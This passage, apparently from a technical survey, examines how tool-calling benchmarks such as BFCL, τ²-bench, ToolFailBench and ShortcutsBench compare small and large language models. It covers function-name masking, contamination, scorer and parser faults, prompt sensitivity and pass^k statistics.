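Lin and colleagues tested this on 294 Seal-Tools requests. They replaced the names of functions, arguments or both with random strings and left the descriptions intact. The table shows how many requests each model got completely right. (The paper is inconsistent about whether these are the 7B models or smaller ones.)

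| Names replaced | xLAM | Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 187 | 228 |
| Functions | 174 | 213 |
| Arguments | 148 | 213 |
| Both | 133 | 212 |

When both function and argument names are replaced, xLAM's accuracy falls by 18 points, which is over four standard errors by the unpaired formula. Hammer's falls by 5 points, which could be chance. Replacing argument names hurts xLAM's accuracy more than replacing function names, which fits the earlier finding that small models fail mostly at filling in arguments.

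Even a model with real skill could reasonably lose some points, because good names carry information and random strings look nothing like ordinary code. The experiment also didn't include a large general model. If GPT-4 had lost 18 points too, xLAM's drop would not be a sign of specialised training.

Hammer does better because Lin and colleagues trained it with the same kind of replacement, which they call function masking. For the weather example, the model might see this function:

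```
qT7xLm2a(Bz9wKe, r4PdVnE)    Forecast for a city on a given day
                             Bz9wKe: the city; r4PdVnE: the day
```

The correct call changes to match:

```
{"name": "qT7xLm2a", "arguments": {"Bz9wKe": "Palo Alto", "r4PdVnE": "tomorrow"}}
```

The model can find the right answer only by reading the descriptions. Lin and colleagues also randomise default values and add them to the descriptions. They mask about a third of the examples and draw a new selection for each pass through the data.

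They also trained the same base models on the original xLAM data, which shows how much the Hammer recipe adds. The BFCL figures here leave out the categories that require running a call. "Other tests" is the average F1 score on Tool-Alpaca, Seal-Tools, Nexus Raven and two levels of API-Bank.

| Base model | Test | Untrained | xLAM data | Hammer recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | BFCL | 72.8 | 76.4 | 80.1 |
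| | Other tests | 59.8 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | BFCL | 32.9 | 71.1 | 72.9 |
| | Other tests | 42.3 | 69.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | BFCL | 46.9 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| | Other tests | 52.7 | 64.7 | 66.2 |

The Hammer recipe adds between 1.5 and 4 points. That gain can't all be attributed to masking, because the recipe also includes the 7,500 examples with no suitable function. Most of the improvement comes from the xLAM data, and much of it carries over to other tests. For Qwen2-7B, that data added less than 4 points on BFCL but almost 15 on the other tests. This suggests that the examples taught more than patterns specific to BFCL, although all of these tests involve similar short tasks.

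When Lin and colleagues trained a model on Seal-Tools examples, heavy masking slowed its progress on the Seal-Tools test but improved its score on API-Bank. Some of what a model learns from unmasked examples therefore helps mainly on tests from the same source. Masking may also hurt performance when the descriptions have too little detail to replace the names.

### Leaked items and practised formats

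Two kinds of training can inflate a benchmark score. In contamination, test items leak into the training data and the model can memorise the answers. A developer can also train the model on thousands of newly written examples of the same kind as the test items, which researchers call training on the test task. The model still has to work out each answer, but it has practised on that exact type of question.

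Contamination is the easier problem to look for. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including some from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a search can catch copied or paraphrased items, but it would miss new requests about different functions, even if they followed BFCL's four types exactly.

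Release dates can also help show whether test items leaked into the training data. Lin and colleagues argue that Hammer's training data came out in January 2024, before Seal-Tools in May and BFCL's second version in August. But part of that data came from DeepSeek-V2, which was released in May 2024, so the January date must be wrong. The data still predates the user-contributed requests in BFCL, which makes a leak of those items unlikely. The expert-written requests from BFCL's first version were already public, so dates can't rule out a leak of those.

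Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for contamination by using scores on MATH-500 to predict scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and checking whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. Across the 90 models, those released later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). This check could miss training on the test task, because practice on competition problems would probably raise both scores.

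Such practice is useful to a company that needs single calls in a fixed format. But the score can mislead people who take it as evidence about longer tasks, unfamiliar interfaces or general ability.

### If calling a function is a narrow skill

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for taking equal scores at face value. The paper counts models of up to about 10 billion parameters as small. It argues that an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, needs very little of what a large model can do, because the agent's prompts and surrounding code confine the model to a few repetitive jobs. A tool call also has to follow one exact format, so the ability to write in other formats is useless, and an occasional lapse into one of them does harm. A small model trained on the right format may therefore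 be more dependable than a general-purpose model.

On this view, we should expect small and large models to tie. Once a model reliably picks the weather function and copies "Palo Alto" and "tomorrow" into it, extra knowledge can't make the call any more correct. Fine-tuning should also bring small models closer to large ones, as it did in the BgGPT family.

The usual objection is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, because a better grasp of language helps even with narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues have four replies:

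- The studies behind this objection keep a model's architecture fixed as it grows, but small models can do better with designs of their own.
- Those studies also ignore fine-tuning, which is cheap for a small model.
- A small model can afford to spend more computation on reasoning before it answers.
- Agents break complex problems into simple steps, which leaves little need for deep understanding.

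The last reply is the most important and the most doubtful. A person or a model has to break the problem down, and if the small model does it, its task is no longer narrow. The second reply compares a fine-tuned small model with a large one that may have had no such training. Belcak and colleagues also cite the reported lead of xLAM-2-8B, a later xLAM model, over GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 as evidence that small models already call tools well enough. But that lead is itself a result on tool-calling tests, so it can't settle whether high scores on them show real skill.

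### A test in a working smart home

Better evidence would come from a real system whose test items didn't exist when the models were trained. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, using Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system running in a household and an office. They tested nine models on 280 cases, covering five jobs that the system gives to a language model. None of the models had special training for Wactorz.

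In two of the jobs, the model only sorts requests into categories. In device control, the job closest to ordinary function calling, the model reads a list of every device in the building, which averages about 28,000 tokens, and writes the calls that carry out a command, or none if the device doesn't exist. The other two jobs are planning an automation and writing its Python code. The table gives accuracy for six of the models, rounded to whole percentages, with the number of cases in brackets.

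| Model | Kind of request (36) | Kind of action (28) | Device control (116) | Planning (50) | Code (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61 | 79 | 62 | 30 | 36 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92 | 93 | 51 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemma4 E4B | 92 | 96 | 82 | 50 | 80 |
| Gemma4 26B | 92 | 96 | 95 | 88 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 93 | 99 | 84 | 100 |

Kasnesis and colleagues compared Gemma4 26B, their best all-round local model, with Anthropic's two Claude models case by case. They found no significant difference on any job except writing code. This supports the idea that many calls don't need the strongest model, but Gemma4 26B isn't a small model as defined here, because it has 26 billion parameters in total, even though it uses only about 4 billion for each token.

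The evidence for some of these ties is also weak. On the 36 request-sorting cases, the paired 90% interval for Sonnet 5's lead over Gemma4 26B runs from about −5 to 11 points. On device control, the two models disagreed on five cases and Sonnet 5 was right on all five (p = 0.06), so a larger test might well have separated them.

The models of about 4 billion parameters match the Claude models at sorting requests but not at device control, where Gemma4 E4B trails Sonnet 5 by 17 points. The two smaller Qwen models fail in opposite ways. Qwen3.5 2B acted on two-thirds of the requests for devices that weren't there, often by operating a different device. Qwen3.5 4B did nothing on 56 of the 77 requests it should have carried out, though it carried out 20 of the other 21 correctly. Neither has mastered even this fairly narrow skill, but Belcak and colleagues could fairly reply that neither was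 fine-tuned for it.

The code results are similar to Lin and colleagues' findings about names. Gemma4 26B matched the Claude models on five of twelve kinds of code but fell behind them where Wactorz's conventions differ from common Python practice, even though the prompt included the rules and examples. Unfamiliar conventions seem to cause trouble for models without specialised training too.

Kasnesis and colleagues then ran 46 requests on the live system, and one person judged the outcomes. Sonnet 5 handled 25 of the 26 direct commands, and the local models handled 24. On the 20 automations, Sonnet 5 succeeded 15 times and the local models 12. When Sonnet 5 did only the planning and coding, the system also succeeded on 15 and cost 28% as much as using Sonnet 5 for everything. The sample is small, but the pattern matches the offline test.

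### Where small models catch up and where they don't

If small models can master some skills but not others, the same split should appear outside tool use. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in the scores of several thousand open models. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, as a function of size and release date:

```
logit(q) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg + θxg
```

q is that near-best score, x is the logarithm of the parameter count, φ(t) is a smooth trend over time, and g is 0 for earlier models and 1 for later ones. The logit, log(q/(1−q)), stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The effect of size is β for earlier models and β + θ for later ones.

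The estimated near-best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the period the data covers on MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on factual knowledge, it rose from 15% to only 52%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models can approach the best scores in mathematics, while larger ones keep their advantage in knowledge.

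But their estimates suggest that size still matters in mathematics. The late effect of size on the logit scale is 0.76 for MATH and 0.47 for MMLU-Pro. If they used the natural logarithm of size, making the 13B model ten times larger would raise its score from 94% to about 99% on MATH and from 52% to about 76% on MMLU-Pro. The gain in points is much smaller on MATH because the score is already close to 100%, but errors there would fall by about four-fifths.

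A simple tool call is probably more like MATH than MMLU-Pro, since the prompt supplies the functions and most of the facts. Small models could therefore plausibly master it. But the rise in MATH scores could partly reflect training on the test task, because developers have worked hard on competition mathematics.

### A test that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers could settle whether a specialised small model has real skill or only fits the test by changing how the test looks but not the skill it requires. They could take BFCL requests on which the small model ties with a large general one, then write new versions with different function names, wording, subject matter and output format. They would keep the number of functions on offer, their similarity and the number of arguments the same. The new items would have to remain private until after the test.

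If the small model has learned the skill, it should still tie with the large model on the new versions, but if it has learned patterns specific to BFCL, its score should fall by more than the large model's. The large model is needed as a control because the new versions may simply be harder. Showing that the two models are still within 3 points of each other would take about 1,400 requests by the formula for equivalence tests, assuming that one model passes and the other fails on a fifth of them.

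The experiment should also include a large model fine-tuned on the small model's training data. If it scores clearly higher than the small model on the new requests, the original tie came from comparing a specialized small model with a general-purpose large one, and size still matters. If it doesn't, and a higher score was possible, the small model has probably mastered this kind of call.

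## How scoring can hide or invent differences

Scoring can produce a tie even when one model gets almost no tool calls right. VectraYX-600M and VectraYX-1B, Spanish-language cybersecurity models with 662 million and 1.1 billion parameters, scored 0.660 and 0.650 on their developer's tool-use test. Santillana (2026) found in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* that only the smaller model was writing tool calls.

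### Credit for naming a tool

The harness looked for the name of the expected tool anywhere in the reply and didn't check for an actual call. By that rule, "You could look this up with `get_weather`" would count as a success on the Palo Alto request, although no software could run it. The larger model wrote loose prose about security topics, which probably mentioned tool names often enough to earn its score. Stricter tests gave very different results:

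| Test | VectraYX-600M | VectraYX-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword score | 0.660 | 0.650 |
| Well-formed calls on examples from its own training data | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 to 6 |
| Calls started on 166 new requests that need one | 166 | 1 |
| New requests handled correctly | 71 | 0 |

(The larger model's results come from several saved versions, which all failed in the same way.)

The exact tie may be a coincidence. In another of the project's records, the larger model never scores above 0.085 on the same measure, and Santillana doesn't explain the difference. The models are also tiny, and the scorer is home-made. BFCL's AST matching requires a call it can parse, so the larger model would have scored almost zero under it. Still, any harness that searches replies for keywords has this weakness.

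On 48 general security questions that need no tool, VectraYX-1B even beats VectraYX-600M, by 56% to 35%, because it hardly ever calls anything.

Santillana later retrained the larger model until it could write calls, then compared it with the smaller one on the 166 new requests. At first the two appeared to tie again, because the new scorer was meant to check that each argument had the right value but a bug let any non-empty value pass. The reported rates work out to 105 calls marked correct for the smaller model and 104 for the retrained one. After the fix, the counts for the same replies were 71 and 89, a significant difference (p = 0.004).

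### Checks that take minutes

Santillana proposes some quick checks for anyone who claims that a small model can use tools:

- Give the model a few requests from its own training data, with the original instructions, and see whether it writes a call that software can parse. If the call is an exact copy of the training answer, it shows only that the model has memorised it.
- Measure the probability that the model's reply will begin with the marker that opens a tool call. For VectraYX-1B this was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so the model was nowhere near making a call.
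- Try new requests that mention names and numbers absent from the training data, including some requests that need no tool.

These checks take minutes on an ordinary processor. The first needs the training data and the second the model's probabilities, so outsiders can often run only the third on a commercial model. They can also read a dozen raw replies, which would have been enough to show that this tie was misleading.

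### One total for several kinds of failure

A scorer can judge every reply correctly and still hide a difference between models by counting different kinds of failure together. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates four kinds. A model can skip a tool it needs, call the tool but ignore the result, add invented details to the result, or call a tool when it should answer directly.

The benchmark has 1,000 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the simulated tool returns a value that contradicts what the model has probably learned. For instance, a finance tool might return an unexpected share price. If the final answer contains the familiar price, the model can't have used the tool's result. The other 250 are control tasks, which offer the same tools but don't require them. A rule-based program and two language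 models label each reply, and the majority label is final.

Soni reports results for 19 models. The table gives the results for nine of them as percentages. The first four columns cover the 750 tasks that need a tool, and the last covers the controls.

| Model | Used the result properly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented details | Controls correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 97.2 |
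| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 98.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.5 | 18.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.0 | 26.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

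Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B are less than 3 points apart in the first column, about one standard error. On the controls, the smaller Qwen model is better by 86 points, because the Llama model calls a tool on 78% of questions that don't need one. A benchmark without such questions would hide the largest difference between the two models and make them look about equal.

A test that checked only whether a model makes a call would hide the advantage of the 70B Llama model over the 8B model. The 8B model makes a call on 79% of the tasks that need one, and the 70B model on 76%. But the 8B model ignores the result on 30% of the tasks, compared with 11% for the 70B model. The larger model's whole 15-point lead comes from what it does after the call, which most single-turn benchmarks don't score.

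Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same total, but Sonnet ignored the tool's result on about 33 tasks and Qwen on about 5, so a developer would need to fix different things in each.

Soni attributes the Llama models' constant tool calling to their family and training. The template that inserts the tool descriptions into a Llama prompt may also be partly responsible, but the experiment didn't vary it.

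Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) use a similar breakdown in *ToolRobustBench*, which disturbs one part of a tool-use task at a time. Across seven models, disturbing the tool's output hurt performance the most. A benchmark that stops at the first tool call can't detect that weakness.

### Wrong and over-strict gold answers

Suppose a benchmark wrongly rejects correct calls on a share e of its items, chosen at random, and wrong calls always fail. A model whose true accuracy is p then scores:

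```
measured accuracy = (1 − e) × p
```

If a benchmark wrongly rejects 10% of every model's correct answers, a perfect model scores 90%, and every gap between models shrinks by a tenth. True accuracies of 92% and 90% become scores of 82.8% and 81.0%.

The faulty items shrink the gap between the models only from 2 points to 1.8, but they also move both scores away from the top of the scale, where random variation is smallest. By the unpaired formula, the number of items needed for a significant difference therefore rises from about 1,570 to about 3,500. Comparing the models item by item avoids most of this increase, because both models fail the faulty items. In the earlier example of a paired comparison, the number needed rises only from about 570 to about 640.

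If a scorer rejects correct calls with probability e and accepts wrong ones with probability f, the measured gap between two models is (1 − e − f) times the true gap. A keyword search has a very high f, so it can reduce a huge gap to almost nothing.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) estimated real error rates by having three experts read the full record of each task and decide whether the model had succeeded.

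| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, version 4 | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| τ²-bench, retail | 112 | 11 (10%) |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 (13%) |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 (31%) |

Eight of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-bench failed a model that had succeeded, and the other three passed a model that had failed. In one task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The model correctly answered $708, but the checker required the text "1628", a total that included cancelled flights. In another, a customer wants to return two orders, and the model only transferred the customer to a human. It passed because the gold answer also left the database unchanged.

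Vaghasiya and colleagues describe 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, of which the model failed 25. In 20 of those failures, the simulated system ended in the wrong state. Some of these 20 were real failures, but others resulted from punctuation or details unrelated to the request. Because the tasks are all multi-turn, the 20% error rate may not apply to BFCL's single-turn requests, where most of the ties between small and large models occur. The audit also introduces a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so its developers had some incentive to find faults.

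*Forethought* (2026) reports similar problems with BFCL's multi-turn scoring, but its reviewers looked only at failed cases, so their corrections could only raise scores. It may draw on the same review, since it also describes about 89 hours of work by three experts.

Some faults affect every model equally. BFCL stores each gold value in a list of acceptable alternatives. *Switchcraft* (2026) explains that the checker mishandles values that are lists of lists, and can reject a call identical to the gold answer. No model can pass such an item, so it only lowers the maximum score. *Switchcraft* also corrected wrong functions and values among CONFETTI's 506 gold answers. GPT-5 flagged the errors and suggested the corrections, which could favour models that answer as GPT-5 does.

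Scoring errors are worse when they affect some models more than others, because they can create a gap between models. Vaghasiya and colleagues tested six models on the 70 tasks in Tool-Veritas and had experts judge the same attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 66 tasks according to both the benchmark and the experts. GPT-4o-mini passed 58 according to the benchmark and 64 according to the experts. The gap between the two models was 11 percentage points under the benchmark's scoring, just large enough to be statistically significant, but only 3 points under the experts'.

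In one case in Soni's data, strict marking favours the small model. The rule-based program, which looks for the tool's value as an exact string, scores Qwen3.5-9B at 70.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 68.9%. With the two language-model judges included, Haiku leads by 76.5% to 70.0%, probably because it more often expresses the right value in different words. No human check confirms that the judges are right.

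In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited benchmarks that test how well models apply written rules. They corrected 27 of the 300 gold answers in a set of tax calculations, where the program that produced the answers had let a figure go negative when the tax form requires zero. The corrections narrowed the gap between two models. Correcting random errors would have widened it, so these errors must have hurt the trailing model more.

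Corrections can also change rankings. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing faulty tasks reordered the models on coding and data-analysis leaderboards. Nobody has shown the same for BFCL or τ²-bench, because Vaghasiya and colleagues ran only one model on each.

### Faults in the parser and the chat template

Before scoring a call, the harness has to use a chat template to convert the conversation into the format the model expects, and then extract the call from the reply. A fault at either step can cause a capable model to get a very low score.

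While Santillana was writing about unreliable harnesses, his project's main harness scored the retrained VectraYX-1B at zero, even though the model had written all eight calls correctly. When the harness converted the model's output to text, it deleted special markers by default, including the one that opens a tool call. A one-line fix raised the score to eight out of eight.

Soni ran 22 models but left three out of the main results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced garbage because of a mismatch in the template or in the conversion to text. GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B made no calls that the harness could run, but in some answers they made up plausible figures and attributed them to a tool. A keyword scorer might well have passed those answers. The parser may have missed real calls from Mistral-7B.

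These three are half of the six models in the study with published sizes below 10 billion parameters. Researchers usually have to set up small open models themselves, while providers handle the formatting for commercial models, so such faults probably affect small open models more often. A large gap in favour of a commercial model may therefore be partly due to the set-up. But large models can be affected too, and GPT-4o's strange last place on BFCL's expert-written requests looks like a problem of this kind.

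A parsing fault can also push every model to the bottom of the scale. Xiao and Cai found that the scorer for a set of 96 tax questions deletes decimal points before it reads the number. It read a correct answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and marked it wrong. Fixing the scorer raised the scores of all three models they tested by more than 80 points. All three must therefore have scored below 20% before the fix, which left little room for differences between them.

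They found the opposite fault in ConditionalQA, a question-answering benchmark. Its scorer leaves out, without warning, any question that has no recorded answer from the model, which can happen when the model's output is invalid. Suppose a small model gives valid answers to 80 out of 100 questions and gets 72 right. It should score 72%, but this scorer would give it 90%, the same as a model that answers all 100 and gets 90 right.

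### One wording of the prompt

Even with a sound parser, the result can depend on the prompt's wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured this in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* by giving six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters the same questions under five wordings of the instructions. The questions covered molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics.

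For each pair of models, the spread is how far the gap between their scores moved between wordings. If model A leads by 10 points under one wording and trails by 7 under another, the spread is 17 points. On the molecule questions, the median spread was also 17 points when models wrote their tool calls as plain text, but only 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's answer.

The models interpreted the tool's answers about equally well under every wording, but how often they called the tool changed. On a question about the number of heavy atoms in a molecule, Qwen3-8B called the right tool under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. On the graph questions, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool almost every time under one wording and less than a third of the time under another.

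Some pairs of models swapped rank when the wording changed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski counted a reversal only if each model led by more than 5 points under some wording. With tools, this happened to 4 of the 15 pairs on molecules, 4 on music and 2 on mathematics. It never happened when the models reasoned without tools. The practical effect was small, however. Picking the best model under one wording and using it under the others lowered accuracy by 3 points on music and by less than 1 point elsewhere.

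Using the models' built-in format for tool calls removed the problem on molecules, where all three models tested with it called a tool every time. The format helped less on graphs and did not help consistently on tables and mathematics, where a model has to combine several results. On molecules, one alternative description of the tools worked about as well as the built-in format, but another left most of the problem in place. A researcher who sees an unexpected gap should therefore try the built-in format and more than one description before attributing the gap to the model.

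Larger models aren't reliably less sensitive to wording. The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters called tools more or less often depending on the wording, while those with 14 billion or more called them almost every time. But Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the study, varied the most.

A model that fails to call a tool because of a small change in wording does have a weakness, so these gaps aren't purely measurement errors. But a benchmark with only one wording can't reveal that weakness, and it may show a tie or a wide gap depending on which wording its builders chose. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recommend testing several wordings and reporting how often each model calls a tool. They also suggest giving the models the tool's answer directly as a check. If two models then perform equally well, both can use the answer, and the difference between them lies in getting it.

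### When every attempt has to succeed

Because a model's replies can vary from run to run, τ-bench reports a score called pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If a model succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is:

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k from all n. With nine successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. The benchmark averages these estimates over all its tasks.

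The pass^k metric, which requires a model to succeed on all k attempts, widens the gap between models much as a long chain of steps does. If two models succeed on 95% and 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, their chances of succeeding eight times in a row are 0.95⁸ = 66% and 0.90⁸ = 43%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 23. The similarly named pass@k requires only one success in k attempts and gives both models practically 100% at k = 8.

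pass^k is most useful when it separates models with the same average. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but their pass^8 scores are 43% and 90%. The second model is much easier to work with, because a company can find the tasks it fails and send them elsewhere. The first might fail on anything.

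But pass^k can also make a doubtful gap look convincing. Suppose the 95% and 90% come from 100 tasks, each attempted once. The 5-point gap is then 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Raising both scores to the eighth power widens the gap to 23 points, but the standard error grows almost in proportion, to about 17 points, so the gap is still only 1.4 standard errors.

Running each task eight times does provide new evidence. If all the tasks are equally hard, the gap in pass^8 is about 3.4 standard errors, but the gap between the models' ordinary averages over the same 800 attempts is about 3.8 standard errors. The extra attempts make the difference clear, and pass^k adds nothing unless the models differ in consistency.

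An unreliable scorer can also hide or invent differences between models. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct attempts at random, a flawless model gets a pass^8 of only 85%. Real scorers can be far less stable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one model 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, where a language model writes new marking criteria for each run and then applies them. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. This spread includes variation in both the model's behaviour and the marking. With this much variation, two models that each ran the benchmark once would have to score about 15 points apart for the gap to be statistically significant.

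## Benchmarks built from real workflows, long conversations and live tools

Accurate scoring can't separate two models that both succeed on every task. Several teams have therefore made the tasks more like real use, with longer sequences of actions, users who leave out information, or live online services. The harder parts of these benchmarks often separate small models from large ones, but the overall scores can still tie.

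### Workflows written by Apple users

Shen and colleagues built ShortcutsBench from automated workflows that users of Apple's Shortcuts app shared on 14 websites. They removed duplicates, downloaded the apps the workflows needed, and extracted descriptions of 1,414 APIs from 88 apps, though the workflows use only 556 of those APIs. They imported every workflow into Shortcuts to check that it ran. GPT-4o then wrote a request for each workflow.

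The average workflow in the collection has 21.6 actions, but the test tasks are much shorter. Shen and colleagues left out workflows that have more than 30 actions or call other workflows. When they measured length, they ignored comments and loop commands and counted only the longest branch. The remaining 5,220 requests average 8.3 actions, and more than half take five or fewer.

| Actions in the task | Requests | Average number of different APIs |
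|---|---|---|
| 1 | 706 | 1.2 |
| 2–5 | 2,169 | 3.4 |
| 6–15 | 1,571 | 8.3 |
| 16–30 | 774 | 13.8 |

The main experiment compared ten models. Almost all chose the right API on single-action tasks, but accuracy fell as tasks grew longer. On tasks with two to five actions, it was 19% lower on average, with drops from 9% for DeepSeek-V2-Chat to 44% for GLM-4-Air, an inexpensive Chinese model. On tasks with six to 15 actions, it was 46% lower, with drops from 38% for Gemini-1.5-Pro to 58% for GLM-4-Air. The strongest open models fell behind the closed ones only on the longest tasks.

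Task length affected argument filling less, at least for strong models. Gemini-1.5-Pro filled in arguments almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, while GPT-4o-mini did considerably worse on the long ones. Every model was worse at extracting a value from the request than at passing on the output of an earlier action. Shen and colleagues conclude that choosing the API is the main bottleneck for the best models. On BFCL's expert-written requests, by contrast, Qwen models of every size named the right function and differed mainly in the arguments.

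The third measure is whether a model detects that it needs input from the user or the device, such as a file or the current date. Overall accuracy ranged from 30.6% for GPT-3.5 to 55.2% for DeepSeek-V2-Coder and had little to do with the models' general strength. GLM-4-Air scored 48.3%, slightly above Gemini-1.5-Pro (46.6%) and further above Qwen2-72B (42.0%). Some of these comparisons rest on very few cases. Several percentages for single-action tasks match whole numbers out of 45, which would give each score a standard error of about 7 points.

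Shen and colleagues say ShortcutsBench distinguishes effectively between models of different intelligence, but they never ran the 3B models from their opening comparison on it. Of the five models in that comparison, only GPT-4o-mini also appears in the main experiment, where every open model has at least 57 billion parameters. The experiment shows that longer tasks separate cheap models from expensive ones, but it doesn't show whether they also separate small models from large ones.

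A side experiment in the appendix does include 7B models, but only on the first three levels. It compares how accurately models trained for agent tasks choose the API with how accurately the models they came from do.

| Model | 1 action | 2–5 actions | 6–15 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.8 | 12.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 38.6 | 26.0 | 35.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 52.1 | 43.1 | 57.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
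| xLAM-7B, trained from Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 50.8 | 66.3 |

Within the Llama-2 family, the 70B model's lead over the 7B model grows from 19 points on single actions to 34 on the longest tasks. These models date from 2023, though, and have context windows of only about 4,000 tokens. Most of them also did better on tasks with six to 15 actions than on tasks with two to five, which suggests the two levels weren't comparable. Training mattered more than size here, as the specialised 7B model beats Llama-2-70B at every level.

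### What each version of BFCL added

BFCL began in 2024 with single-turn requests that experts wrote. According to the release notes of Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, version 2 followed in August 2024 with requests contributed by companies and users. Version 3 added conversations a month later, and version 4 added web search and memory in July 2025.

Version 3 has 3,951 single-turn cases and 1,000 multi-turn ones, according to *LoopTool* (2025), a paper on training models for tool calls. The test software checks the resulting state of the system after every turn, so a model that moves the wrong file in the first turn fails even if it handles the second request well. The documentation of EvalScope, an open-source testing toolkit, lists an ordinary set of conversations and three harder sets, which involve a missing argument, a missing function, or a very long context.

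Version 4 also changed what counts. EvalScope gives the formula for the overall score:

```
overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn
        + 0.1 × Live + 0.1 × Non-Live + 0.1 × hallucination
```

The "agentic" tasks test web search and memory, and the "hallucination" part tests whether a model declines requests that no available function suits. If every case in version 3 had counted equally, single-turn tests would have made up 80% of the score. In version 4 they make up 30%, including the hallucination part. A small model that ties with a large one on every single-turn part but trails by 20 points on conversations and agentic tasks now trails by 14 points overall. A 10-point lead on the Non-Live requests adds only one point to the overall score.

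Patil and colleagues found that the best models excel at single-turn calls but still have trouble with memory and long-horizon reasoning. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) reports BFCL's parts separately because a model can score near the maximum on the Non-Live requests and still fail the conversations.

Neither finding shows that the new parts separate models by size. In the tests by Sassella and colleagues, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B tied on the conversations too.

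The agentic part of BFCL may separate small and large models better. Wizwand's *Tool Use on BFCL Agentic v4 (out-of-distribution)*, which collects results from other papers, lists Qwen3-8B at 16% on web search, Qwen3-14B at 34% and Qwen3-32B at 32%. On memory, the three models score 18.9%, 25.2% and 25.0%. Web search separates the 8B and 32B models far more clearly than BFCL's single-turn requests, where Xu, Deng and colleagues found gaps of only 1 and 3 points. However, web search doesn't separate the 14B model from the 32B one. The same list has xLAM-2-70B, a large model trained for tool calling, at 13% on web search, below the general-purpose 8B model.

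*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects large models' scores from developers' reports, the BFCL leaderboard and the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its BFCL figures seem to cover only the tests that each version added. For instance, GPT-4o's 70.5% for version 2 is also its score on the Live requests in Xu, Deng and colleagues' results. The table gives seven of the ten models, with their scores on τ²-bench's telecom tasks for comparison.

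| Model | Version 2: Live requests | Version 3: conversations | Version 4: search and memory | τ²-bench telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 81.7 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.1 | 54.8 | 71.7 | 45.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.8 | 48.8 | 42.1 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 33.0 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 42.5 | 64.7 | 25.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 64.0 | 25.0 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 58.3 | 28.5 | 71.1 | 96.7 |

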